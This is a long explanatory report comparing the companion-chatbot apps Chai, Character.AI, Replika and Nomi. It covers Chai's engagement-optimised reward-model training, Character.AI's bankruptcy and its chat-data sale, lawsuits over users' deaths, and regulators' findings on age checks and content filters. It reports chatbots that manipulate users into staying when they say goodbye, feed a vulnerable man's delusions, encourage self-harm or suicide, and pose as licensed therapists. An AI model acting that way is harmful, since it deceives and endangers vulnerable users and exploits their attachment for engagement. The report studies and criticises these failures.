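# Chai Research compared with Replika, Character.AI and Nomi

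## The companies and how they make money

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters rather than as tools for tasks. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes the replies, and the app gives the chatbot a name and a personality. Chai Research, a small company in Palo Alto, California, makes a companion app called Chai. Its competitors include Character.AI, from Character Technologies; Replika, from Luka; and Nomi, from Glimpse.AI. All four apps depend on people coming back to talk. By late 2026, Chai was reporting fast-growing revenue, while Character Technologies was in bankruptcy.

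### Two kinds of product

William Beauchamp began building Chai with his sister in Cambridge, England, in 2020, according to the company (CHAI, 2025). In Chowdhry's *CHAI AI Surpasses $80 Million ARR At $2.4 Billion Estimated Valuation*, Beauchamp says he moved the company to Palo Alto in 2022 because he could find talented engineers there. Former Google researchers founded Character Technologies in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

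Chai and Character.AI both offer a feed of characters. Users can write and publish characters for strangers to talk to, but most people browse what others have made. Replika and Nomi centre on one lasting companion that the user sets up. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes Replika as the more intimate and emotionally supportive kind of product. Users supply a feed's content, as they do on a social network, but the company must police what they publish. Beauchamp named this among Chai's main challenges in PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026). A single-companion app has no such feed to police, and its business relies on the user's attachment to one persona.

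When De Freitas and colleagues examined the apps in 2025, Chai, Character.AI and Replika all sold premium add-ons, and Chai also showed advertisements. Chai has described its app in publicity as "sometimes regarded as the best free AI chatbot". Character.AI also lets people chat for free. According to the investment-research firm Sacra, its c.ai+ subscription costs $9.99 a month and gives users priority at busy times, faster replies, voice calls with characters and early access to new features.

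Companion apps are expensive to operate because each reply requires running a language model on costly chips. An app makes money only if subscriptions and advertising bring in more than it costs to serve all its users, including the many who pay nothing.

### Chai's stated revenue

Chai reports its income as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income projected over twelve months. All the figures in this paragraph originate with Chai. In March 2025 the company put its ARR at over $30 million, with 12 employees and more than a million daily users. In its next announcement, it reported $58 million for the end of 2025, up from $20 million at the start of that year and above a $50 million target (CHAI, 2026). Chowdhry reported $80 million at the end of the first quarter of 2026, and the company's July 2026 release has $100 million in its headline.

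The headline of the July release gives $100 million as ARR, but the text says "over $100M a year in revenue". ARR is an annual rate at one moment, so in a company growing this fast it is well above what customers have paid over the past year. By Chai's own figures, ARR was $58 million in December 2025 and $80 million at the end of March, so subscribers must have paid well under $100 million over the twelve months to July. Advertising would add something to that. Chai said that in 2025 it spent a significant portion of its capital on acquiring users and expected to earn the money back in less than a year. None of the releases gives the company's computing costs or profit.

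Chowdhry also reported an "estimated" valuation of $2.4 billion, thirty times Chai's ARR at the time. He names no completed funding round at that valuation, and no investor is on record as having paid it. He puts total investment in Chai at a little over $55 million.

### How Chai trained its chatbots for engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes Chai's early training method. It argues that developers should optimise social chatbots for how engaging and entertaining they are. The models used are long out of date, and the paper is no guide to what runs in the app today, but it shows in detail what Chai was aiming for and how it measured success.

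The team started with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on novels and other literature to change how it replied. The resulting chatbots were more captivating than earlier ones trained on ordinary dialogue, which were bland.

They then needed a signal for engagement that did not require paid reviewers, and they found it in what users were already doing:

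- **Continuing.** If a conversation stopped, the team labelled the last reply, or the last few, as 0 (not engaging) and all earlier replies as 1.
- **Regenerating.** Chai has a button that asks for a different reply. A reply that the user replaced got a 0 and any other reply a 1.
- **Rating.** The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and the team turned high ratings into 1s.

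With labels taken from a collection of 50 million partial conversations, the team trained a second, smaller model, the reward model. Its input is the recent conversation plus one possible reply, and its output is the probability that the reply would earn a 1:

R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

The chatbot drafts four replies to each message. The reward model scores all four and the app shows the user only the highest-scoring one, so the chatbot needs no retraining. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but the team stayed with four. Each extra draft adds to the computing cost, and slower replies shorten conversations, by 3% for one second of added delay.

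Irvine and colleagues tested reward models on Chai's users by giving some the plain chatbot and others the chatbot with a reward model. They measured conversation length, the average number of messages a user sent in a session. In a longer test, they compared three reward models, each against a chatbot with none, and also measured retention, the share of new users still using the app on the thirtieth day.

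| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model optimized only to keep conversations going produced the longest sessions but the smallest gain in retention. Use of the regenerate button was a better indicator of who would return. The retention gains have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Some of the paper's other numbers need more caution. The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the experiments is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. A few results still appear as a placeholder "X".

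For all three signals, a user who stays up late because the story is good generates the same labels as one who stays up because they are in distress.

Later publications pursued the same goal with different methods. In June 2023 the company published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, built around content safeguarding, system robustness and operational transparency. The next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), dealt with cost by having the app randomly choose one of three small models, of 6 to 13 billion parameters, for each reply. Each model continued from what the others had written. In a thirty-day test on Chai's users, the mixture held people's attention better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 while using about a twentieth of the computation. The three models still used the 2023 technique of drafting several replies and using a reward model to select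 one.

In a June 2025 release, Chai Research promoted training on human preference signals, which it credited with higher day-30 retention. The company's *Applied Research* ties better AI directly to "metrics such as monetization and engagement". A July 2026 release, issued while Apple's App Store was reviewing the app, announced a new safety and governance system and still described Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI".

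### What the apps do when a user says goodbye

A company that trains its chatbots for engagement might make it hard for users to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors tested this on six popular companion apps, including Chai, Character.AI and Replika but not Nomi. The AI model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times per app, and two people independently judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

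They looked for six tactics in chatbots' replies to a goodbye: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something worth staying for, claiming that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and writing as though the chatbot were physically holding the user back. The first was the most common and made up about a third of the manipulative answers.

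| App | Manipulative answers to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers included Flourish, a wellness app, as a contrast and left it out of their headline average of 37%. Chai scored lowest of the other five apps, which doesn't fit well with the simple idea that training for engagement makes chatbots clingy. With 200 trials each, the gap between Chai and Character.AI is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between Character.AI and Replika is not. The test covers only a single moment after a very short conversation, so it doesn't show how a chatbot behaves towards someone who has talked to it every night for a year. On the feed apps, the result may also depend on which characters the researchers happened to talk to.

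The same paper reports an experiment on whether such answers work. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot the researchers had built and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Enjoyment did not explain the effect. Curiosity helped explain both the extra time and the extra messages after that line. Anger helped explain the extra messages after every manipulative farewell tested, but not the extra time. In a further experiment, the manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, so a company that uses them may keep people chatting longer but lose subscribers.

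### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI had a large audience. Investors put $150 million into the company in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, and Google later rehired its founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to Futurism. After that deal, the company moved away from building its own language models and towards adapting open ones.

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reported on the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats Koebler's figures. Computing cost Character.AI $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million a month and sometimes brought in less than $1 million. Revenue from all sources, including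 advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month, though PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that monthly revenue "exceeded" $5.3 million.

Adams said the company had tried to close the gap by moving its models to cheaper chips, cutting staff, launching in-app advertising in mid-2025 and adding in-app purchases in early 2026. Computing still cost $56.1 million from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, and salaries and benefits cost another $19.7 million. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it called an improvement. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users. At 20 million users, even the best month's revenue comes to about 27 cents per user, compared with roughly 35 cents a month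 for computing in 2026.

Chai claims $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which implies about $8.3 million a month from subscriptions, three times Character.AI's best month. Demand was growing across the industry. PYMNTS puts mobile revenue from companion apps at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023. Chai also uses small open models and has only around 15 staff, which probably kept its costs down. But without knowing what Chai spends on computing, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has solved the cost problem that sank Character.AI or still has it despite growing faster.

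Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Under this US procedure, a company keeps operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", which included lawsuits over harm to young users. It warned that it would shut the platform down if it received no workable bid. Koebler reports that the company said the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

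### The auction and the dispute over chat histories

Two opening bids set the minimum for the auction. Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology. Character.AI chose a $10 million offer for the app from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that was one day old. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

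Character.AI announced the results of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to certain intellectual property and for certain legal claims that Character.AI holds, but not for the app or users' chats. The two bids total about a twentieth of investors' 2023 valuation of Character.AI, which is a reason to treat Chai's estimated valuation with care.

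The app's new owner would also receive its users' conversations, and the states object to that. On 14 October, their attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract then left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million contract on 16 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, that contract depended on a court order transferring the chats without users' further consent, and its promises about users' privacy would lapse once the sale closed.

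By 24 November, 42 attorneys general had asked the court to reject the plan. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) describes their case, based on a release from California's attorney general. The data covers more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It links each chat to a user's profile and includes the risk scores Character.AI gave users it had flagged. Some of the chats are sexually explicit, and in others people confided in characters posing as therapists or doctors. The attorneys general also note that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

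Character.AI replies that Smirks and Pangs is buying a service to run, and that the chats must be transferred with it so that people keep their accounts and characters. It also says the buyer will not receive accounts or data from users under 18. If the court holds the parties to that, it addresses the states' most serious complaint, at least for the children Character.AI knows about. The buyer could still receive data from children who signed up with a false birth date, and it would still receive the adults' conversations. The states want the buyer to remain bound by the original privacy commitments.

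As of 6 December, both sales still await approval, and Judge Brendan Shannon is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the sales around 31 December. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, the platform can go to a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings.

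## Deaths, lawsuits and penalties

Character.AI has faced many more lawsuits over harm to young users than Chai, Replika or Nomi, and some were still pending when it entered bankruptcy in October 2026. Families blame companion chatbots for at least three deaths, those of one Chai user and two Character.AI users. No court is known to have held the maker of a companion chatbot liable for a death. The best-known cases were settled without a finding on fault, so most of the accounts below come from a family or a state and have not been tested at trial.

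### Chai and the death of "Pierre"

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man it called Pierre, who had spent six weeks talking to a Chai character named Eliza. He was a health researcher in his thirties with young children. According to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), he had become very worried about the climate about two years earlier and had begun isolating himself from his family. He came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent disaster.

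His widow, whom La Libre called Claire, gave the newspaper his conversations and said that without Eliza, he would still be here. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that Eliza told Pierre his wife and children were dead, wrote "I feel that you love me more than her", and promised that the two of them would live together in paradise. Claire said he began asking whether Eliza would save the planet if he killed himself. De Standaard reports that the chatbot seemed to encourage him when he proposed sacrificing himself.

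She may be right, but there is not enough published evidence to be sure. Pierre had a history of psychological difficulties, according to De Standaard, and his fears and isolation began long before he used the app. The excerpts show a chatbot feeding a vulnerable man's delusions, which is serious whatever caused his death, but they do not show what he would have done without it. Neither his full conversations nor his medical history is public, and no court or coroner is known to have made a finding. The AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* lists seven press reports, all based on La Libre's reporting.

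Chai's co-founder Thomas Rialan told De Standaard that the chatbots "are meant to be friends" and that the company had never intended to harm anyone. He told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the underlying open model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. Chai published a paper on training chatbots for engagement the same month, but the paper doesn't show whether that method selected any of Eliza's replies to Pierre. His co-founder, William Beauchamp, said the team had worked around the clock to add a crisis message to the app.

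As of 6 December 2026, there is no publicly known lawsuit or fine against Chai Research over the death of Pierre or any other user, though a confidential settlement would not appear in public records.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

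Garcia alleged that Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was still rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys. He withdrew from his family, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told Daenerys that he would come home to her. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the chatbot answered "please do my sweet king". He died soon afterwards.

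Neither of those last messages mentions suicide, so Garcia's case rested more on the app's design than on any one reply. She argued that the design had made her son dependent on a character he believed was real.

On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided only whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies* could continue. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she said the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that they were.

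The defendants had compared Character.AI's characters with those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas, and that the defendants had not shown how a chatbot's output does the same. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. Conway left open, for later in the case, whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

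Conway also ruled on product liability. Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, but courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Character.AI argued that its app was a service. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore proceed with her claims that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content and used characters with human mannerisms.

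Conway also let the negligence claims go ahead, finding that the defendants had released an app that posed a foreseeable risk they could control. She found it plausible that Google was liable as a component supplier and for knowingly helping Character.AI. She dismissed only one type of claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell, not at his mother.

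In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that Conway got both main points wrong. He says that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the hard question is who the speaker is. He also thinks the line between an app's design and its content is illusory, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. Some of Garcia's claims support this, since the human mannerisms she objected to include words such as "Uhm" in the chatbot's replies. But the lack of an age check does not depend on what the chatbot writes. Goldman argues that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so their absence cannot be a defect. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages.

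### The other families and the settlements

More families sued after Garcia. *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (Tiku, 2026) describes two cases. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, allege that she took her own life after extensive conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. In Texas, a mother alleges that her 17-year-old son became dependent on the app, withdrew from his family, lost 20 pounds and began injuring himself. Her complaint includes screenshots in which a chatbot suggested self-harm as a way to cope with sadness.

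In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle these two cases, along with Garcia's and two others. Conway dismissed Garcia's case on 7 January. The parties had 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The other settlements were not yet final. By June, *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) described the first group as finalised on confidential terms, with no admission of wrongdoing.

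The settlements spared the families a trial but, as Goldman told Tiku at the time, also ended the case most likely to produce a clear ruling on whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes. Conway never had to revisit the speech question, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Other families' suits continued, and Levine reported that no court had found a defendant liable in any of them.

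Garcia worked with a California state senator on a bill, signed in October 2025, that lets families sue chatbot operators who fail to make their products safe. The law applies to companies other than Character.AI, so a family in California may now have a clearer way to sue a smaller company such as Chai.

### Kentucky and the other states

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies and its two founders. Its claims rest partly on consumer-protection and data-protection law, and unlike the families, it does not have to prove that the app caused a particular death. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the main allegations are that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, that it collected children's data without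 parental consent, and that characters labelled as therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice. Some characters came from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation.

The state filed an unredacted version of its complaint on 7 October 2026, less than a week before the company's bankruptcy filing. It includes conversations from 2025, after Garcia had sued. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several. One chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-injury. In March 2025 a user reported to the company's help centre that a chatbot had mocked them as a mentally ill "kid" and urged them to kill themselves.

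If these records are genuine, Character.AI's safeguards were still failing a year after Sewell's death, and the company had received at least one direct warning. But the complaint quotes only fragments of the conversations and does not give the users' ages, although Kentucky alleges that some were children. It is also unclear how often such replies occurred. Oberoi could not reproduce them in October 2026. By then Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors and added crisis tools. Google denies any part in developing Character.AI's products, according to DoNews (2026), a Chinese outlet summarising a Reuters report.

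No court is known to have ruled on Kentucky's allegations. US bankruptcy law generally pauses private lawsuits against a bankrupt company. States can still enforce their laws, but they cannot collect a money judgment in the usual way during the bankruptcy. Kentucky could therefore win its case but collect little of any money awarded.

Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026, alleging the unauthorised practice of medicine. Levine reports that one character posed as a psychiatrist and gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number. Several other states have been investigating the company since Garcia's lawsuit. Their inquiry has identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). This is the investigators' view, not a court's finding.

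### Replika's fine in Italy and the complaint in the United States

Replika's most serious known penalty came in February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned its maker, Luka, from processing Italians' personal data, which in effect blocked the app in Italy. The authority said Replika posed "real risks to children" and that Luka was processing minors' data without a valid legal basis, in breach of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

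The authority then fined Luka €5 million in May 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, gives three grounds: inadequate age verification, an insufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and a lack of transparency about how Luka used data. Mills mentions no appeal. The authority could impose the fine without deciding whether a conversation with Replika had injured anyone, so the fine cannot be compared with a wrongful-death claim as a measure of harm.

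Vice reported in 2023 that Replika's chatbots had sent sexual messages to users who said they did not want them. When Luka then restricted erotic role-play, some users who had come to depend on their companions suffered mental health crises.

In January 2025 three organisations sent a 67-page complaint about Luka to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They alleged that Luka had used fake testimonials, manipulative prompts to buy upgrades and design choices that exploited vulnerable users. Such a complaint asks the agency to investigate but doesn't begin a court case. No publicly known FTC action against Luka has resulted from it.

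### Nomi and the argument against censorship

No death is publicly linked to Nomi. In the best-known incident, reported by Eileen Guo in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2025, a Nomi chatbot told a user named Al Nowatzki to kill himself and gave him explicit instructions. Nowatzki liked to push chatbots to extremes and had steered the conversation into a story in which his companion was dead. He did not intend to harm himself, and he shared the screenshots because he worried about more vulnerable users.

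When he complained, Nomi's maker, Glimpse.AI, replied that it did not want to censor its AI's language and thoughts. The company later told the magazine that blocking words or refusing sensitive subjects could also do serious harm, and that it preferred to teach the AI to listen and care. This concern has some merit, because a chatbot that shuts down at the word "suicide" may leave a distressed person alone. But a company can stop its chatbot from giving instructions without ending the conversation, and Glimpse.AI did not explain in either reply why it had failed to do so.

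### Letters and orders to several companies

Officials have also written to several companion companies at once. In April 2025 two Democratic US senators, Alex Padilla and Peter Welch, wrote to Character Technologies, Chai Research and Luka, but not Glimpse.AI, about their safety practices. That August, 44 attorneys general warned a larger group of AI companies, including Chai and Luka, against exposing children to sexualised conversations. In December another coalition of attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. The recipients included the makers of all four apps, as well as Google, Meta and OpenAI.

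In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Chai, Luka and Glimpse.AI received no order. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so receiving one does not imply that a company broke the law.

### Why lawsuits do not rank the apps by danger

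Character.AI has by far the longest legal record of the four companies, but its audience was probably several times larger than Chai's, and a company with more users will face more complaints even if its app is no more dangerous.

Some deaths would also occur among so many people whatever app they used. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,800 people would die by suicide each year in a group of about 20 million, the size of Character.AI's audience. Some of them will have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died, so the content of the conversations matters more than the number of deaths.

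Age also affects who sues. Character.AI had many registered users under 18, and parents who lose a child make sympathetic plaintiffs. Pierre was an adult, and he lived in Belgium. The families suing Character.AI are in the United States, where lawyers often take injury cases for a share of the payout and specialist firms represent many families at once.

A defendant's wealth also affects whether families sue. All five families who settled with Character.AI had also sued Google, which can afford to pay far more than a start-up. A family suing Chai would face a small company with no comparable partner. The absence of known lawsuits against Chai and Nomi is therefore weak evidence that their apps are safer. A fair ranking would need the rate of serious incidents among users of similar age and health, and no public figures provide this for all four apps.

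## Age limits and content rules

The fullest comparison of the apps' safeguards is *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent notices to the makers of Chai, Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI, another companion service, which has since withdrawn from Australia. The notices required the companies to explain how they had protected children from July to September 2025.

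The four companies that received notices from the regulator answered the same questions about the same three months, which makes their answers easier to compare than press releases or lawsuits. Replika's maker, Luka, did not receive a notice. The regulator did no technical testing, so its findings are based on what the companies told it. It also withheld some details for public safety.

### Minimum ages

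eSafety's guide *Chai AI* lists the app's minimum age as 18, and Chai Research's German App Store listing carried an 18+ rating in June 2026. Nomi and Replika also restrict their services to adults. Character.AI has long accepted teenagers and, during the period eSafety examined, ran a separate version for under-18s with fewer characters, stricter filters, parental controls and a notification after an hour's use.

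Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birth date to an identity document or face scan. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi relied on app store ratings, on users stating their own age, or on both. A child can lie about their age, and store ratings were little better because Apple's age controls worked only if parental controls were on. eSafety concluded that none of the services had robust age assurance.

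When they found a user below their minimum age, Character.AI and Nomi permanently banned or suspended the account, but Chai took no action. Chai's inaction is harder to excuse than a weak age check, because closing an account requires no new technology.

In 2026 eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 and found that 5% had ever used Character.AI, 1% Chai and 0.3% Nomi. Australia has about 2.5 million people of that age, so roughly 125,000 had used Character.AI, 25,000 Chai and 7,500 Nomi. The Chai and Nomi estimates are rough because they rest on about 20 and six children in the sample, respectively. All the figures include children who tried an app only once. Character.AI's rules allowed teenagers, but every child who used Chai or Nomi was below those apps' minimum age.

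### Changes since the notices

Character.AI began ending open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, after families sued it. According to eSafety, it ended chat for minors in Australia in early 2026 and introduced age checks at about the same time. eSafety does not describe how the checks work. A child who passes the checks as an adult can still chat. Nomi told eSafety that it had improved its age checks or intended to.

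Chai stopped offering free access in Australia on 8 March 2026. Australians can still download the app, but they need a paid subscription to chat. Most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect the next day. The codes require online services to protect children from pornography and self-harm material. A court can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach of the country's online safety codes and standards.

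A paywall probably deters children who are just curious, but a teenager with a payment card or access to a parent's app store account could still subscribe. On 9 March, Chai AI (2026) announced that it would adopt age-verification tools from Apple and Google in stages. At the time, it was still relying on store ratings and users' own statements of their age.

Character.AI's ban also led some teenagers to look for other apps. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes small developers recruiting them on Reddit. One, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was trying to capitalise on people leaving Character.AI and that his core users were "16 to 25, give or take". Many of the platforms the journalists reviewed required only a ticked box as proof of age. The article includes no estimate of how many minors moved and no information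 on whether any went to Chai. A teenager who swaps Character.AI for an app with no filters may be worse off, so the number of minors leaving Character.AI is a poor measure of the ban's success.

### Rules on sexual content

The apps also differ in what they allow adults to do. Chai let users turn "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, mostly sexual or violent material, on or off. eSafety calls the app uncensored in its guide and warns that sexual and violent themes may appear unprompted. Chai Research nevertheless described sexual content or nudity as "infrequent" in its App Store listing, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's description.

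Chai uses classifiers, models that sort material into categories, to find characters unsuitable for children. It removes those characters from its public feed and default search. This makes people less likely to come across them, but it does not change what the characters write.

Character.AI filtered NSFW material for all users, and more strictly for those under 18. When it filtered part of a chat, it showed the user a warning about its rules. Nomi let users describe a companion's backstory, appearance, preferences and boundaries. It blocked certain keywords to stop users from creating companions that appeared to be children, and it did not let users share their companions with others.

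All three companies told eSafety that they regarded child sexual abuse material as unlawful or harmful, but they handled requests for it differently:

- **Chai** handed the conversation to a separate model trained to refuse and to condemn the request.
- **Nomi** suspended users for seven days if they asked repeatedly. The regulator called this inappropriate for unlawful material.
- **Character.AI** did not ban or suspend users for requesting new material, but it did so when the chatbot's replies contained it.

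US law requires companies to report such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they find it. Neither Chai nor Nomi told the regulator that it reported material to the centre or the police. Character.AI reported material that investigators had already identified, but not new material in users' prompts.

Tightening the rules on an established companion can be difficult, as Luka found with Replika. In February 2023, the month of Italy's ban, Luka restricted erotic role-play, and the change distressed some users. In March it let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version but kept the restrictions for newer users. A new filter may affect Replika users more than Character.AI users because it changes their only companion rather than one character among many.

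The best evidence of Replika's current behaviour comes from SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a French university law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI using profiles of vulnerable users. They found that Replika had strong guardrails but also a design that fostered dependency. When one tester asked a Replika companion to be their girlfriend, it replied "I'd love that".

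SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC found deception and sexualised content "without protections" on Character.AI, which conflicts with the company's account of its filters. They used only a few profiles, so their result does not show how often the filters fail, but it is a reason not to accept the companies' answers to the Australian regulator without checking them.

### Checks on prompts and replies

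An app can screen the user's message before the chatbot answers (a prompt check) and the reply before the user sees it (an output check). Prompt checks can catch an open request for prohibited material. Output checks are also necessary because a chatbot may write something sexual or dangerous in response to an innocent message.

Each app uses several models for tasks such as writing text, making images or producing speech. eSafety asked about the checks on each model, and Character.AI reported both kinds of check on every relevant one.

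Chai had no prompt checks for sexual content, self-harm or child sexual abuse material on 22% of its models. The published percentages fit a total of nine models, so two would be unchecked. They also suggest that three of the nine are voice models, because the regulator counted voice models when it assessed prompt checks but not output checks. The regulator does not identify the two unchecked models. If they only read text aloud, the gap is less serious than it looks.

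Chai checked the replies of all the relevant models it hosted itself with a reward model, the kind of scoring model it had earlier trained to predict engagement. A reward model can favour a safer reply over a riskier one, but without a cut-off it may let through the least bad of several poor replies. An outside partner hosted one more of Chai's models and checked the prompts but not the replies.

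Nomi did not check prompts for sexual content or self-harm on half of its models, including the one it had developed itself. The regulator's text and figure captions contradict each other on how many of Nomi's models lacked output checks. The share is 33% in the text and 67% in the caption for pornography, and 17% and 83% for self-harm. According to the text, Nomi's main proprietary model had no output check for pornography.

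The coverage figures don't show how well any of the checks work. Character.AI said its monitoring did not produce a standard error rate. Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, and Nomi either no longer recorded them or did not know them. All three companies also used red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Chai and Character.AI said they tested every model in use, while Nomi tested only some.

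All three companies used past conversations to fine-tune their models, so what users write can also affect how the chatbots behave later. Chai said it removed harmful material before training and used a "family friendly score" to penalise toxic replies. The score gives Chai's training an aim besides engagement, but the company has not published how much weight the score carries.

### Safety staff and user reports

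Automated checks need people to test them, review difficult cases and answer complaints. eSafety asked each company how many people did this work on 30 September 2025, and how many user reports of rule breaches it had confirmed in the previous three months. The figures for user reports are worldwide.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated |
| Confirmed reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | 0 |
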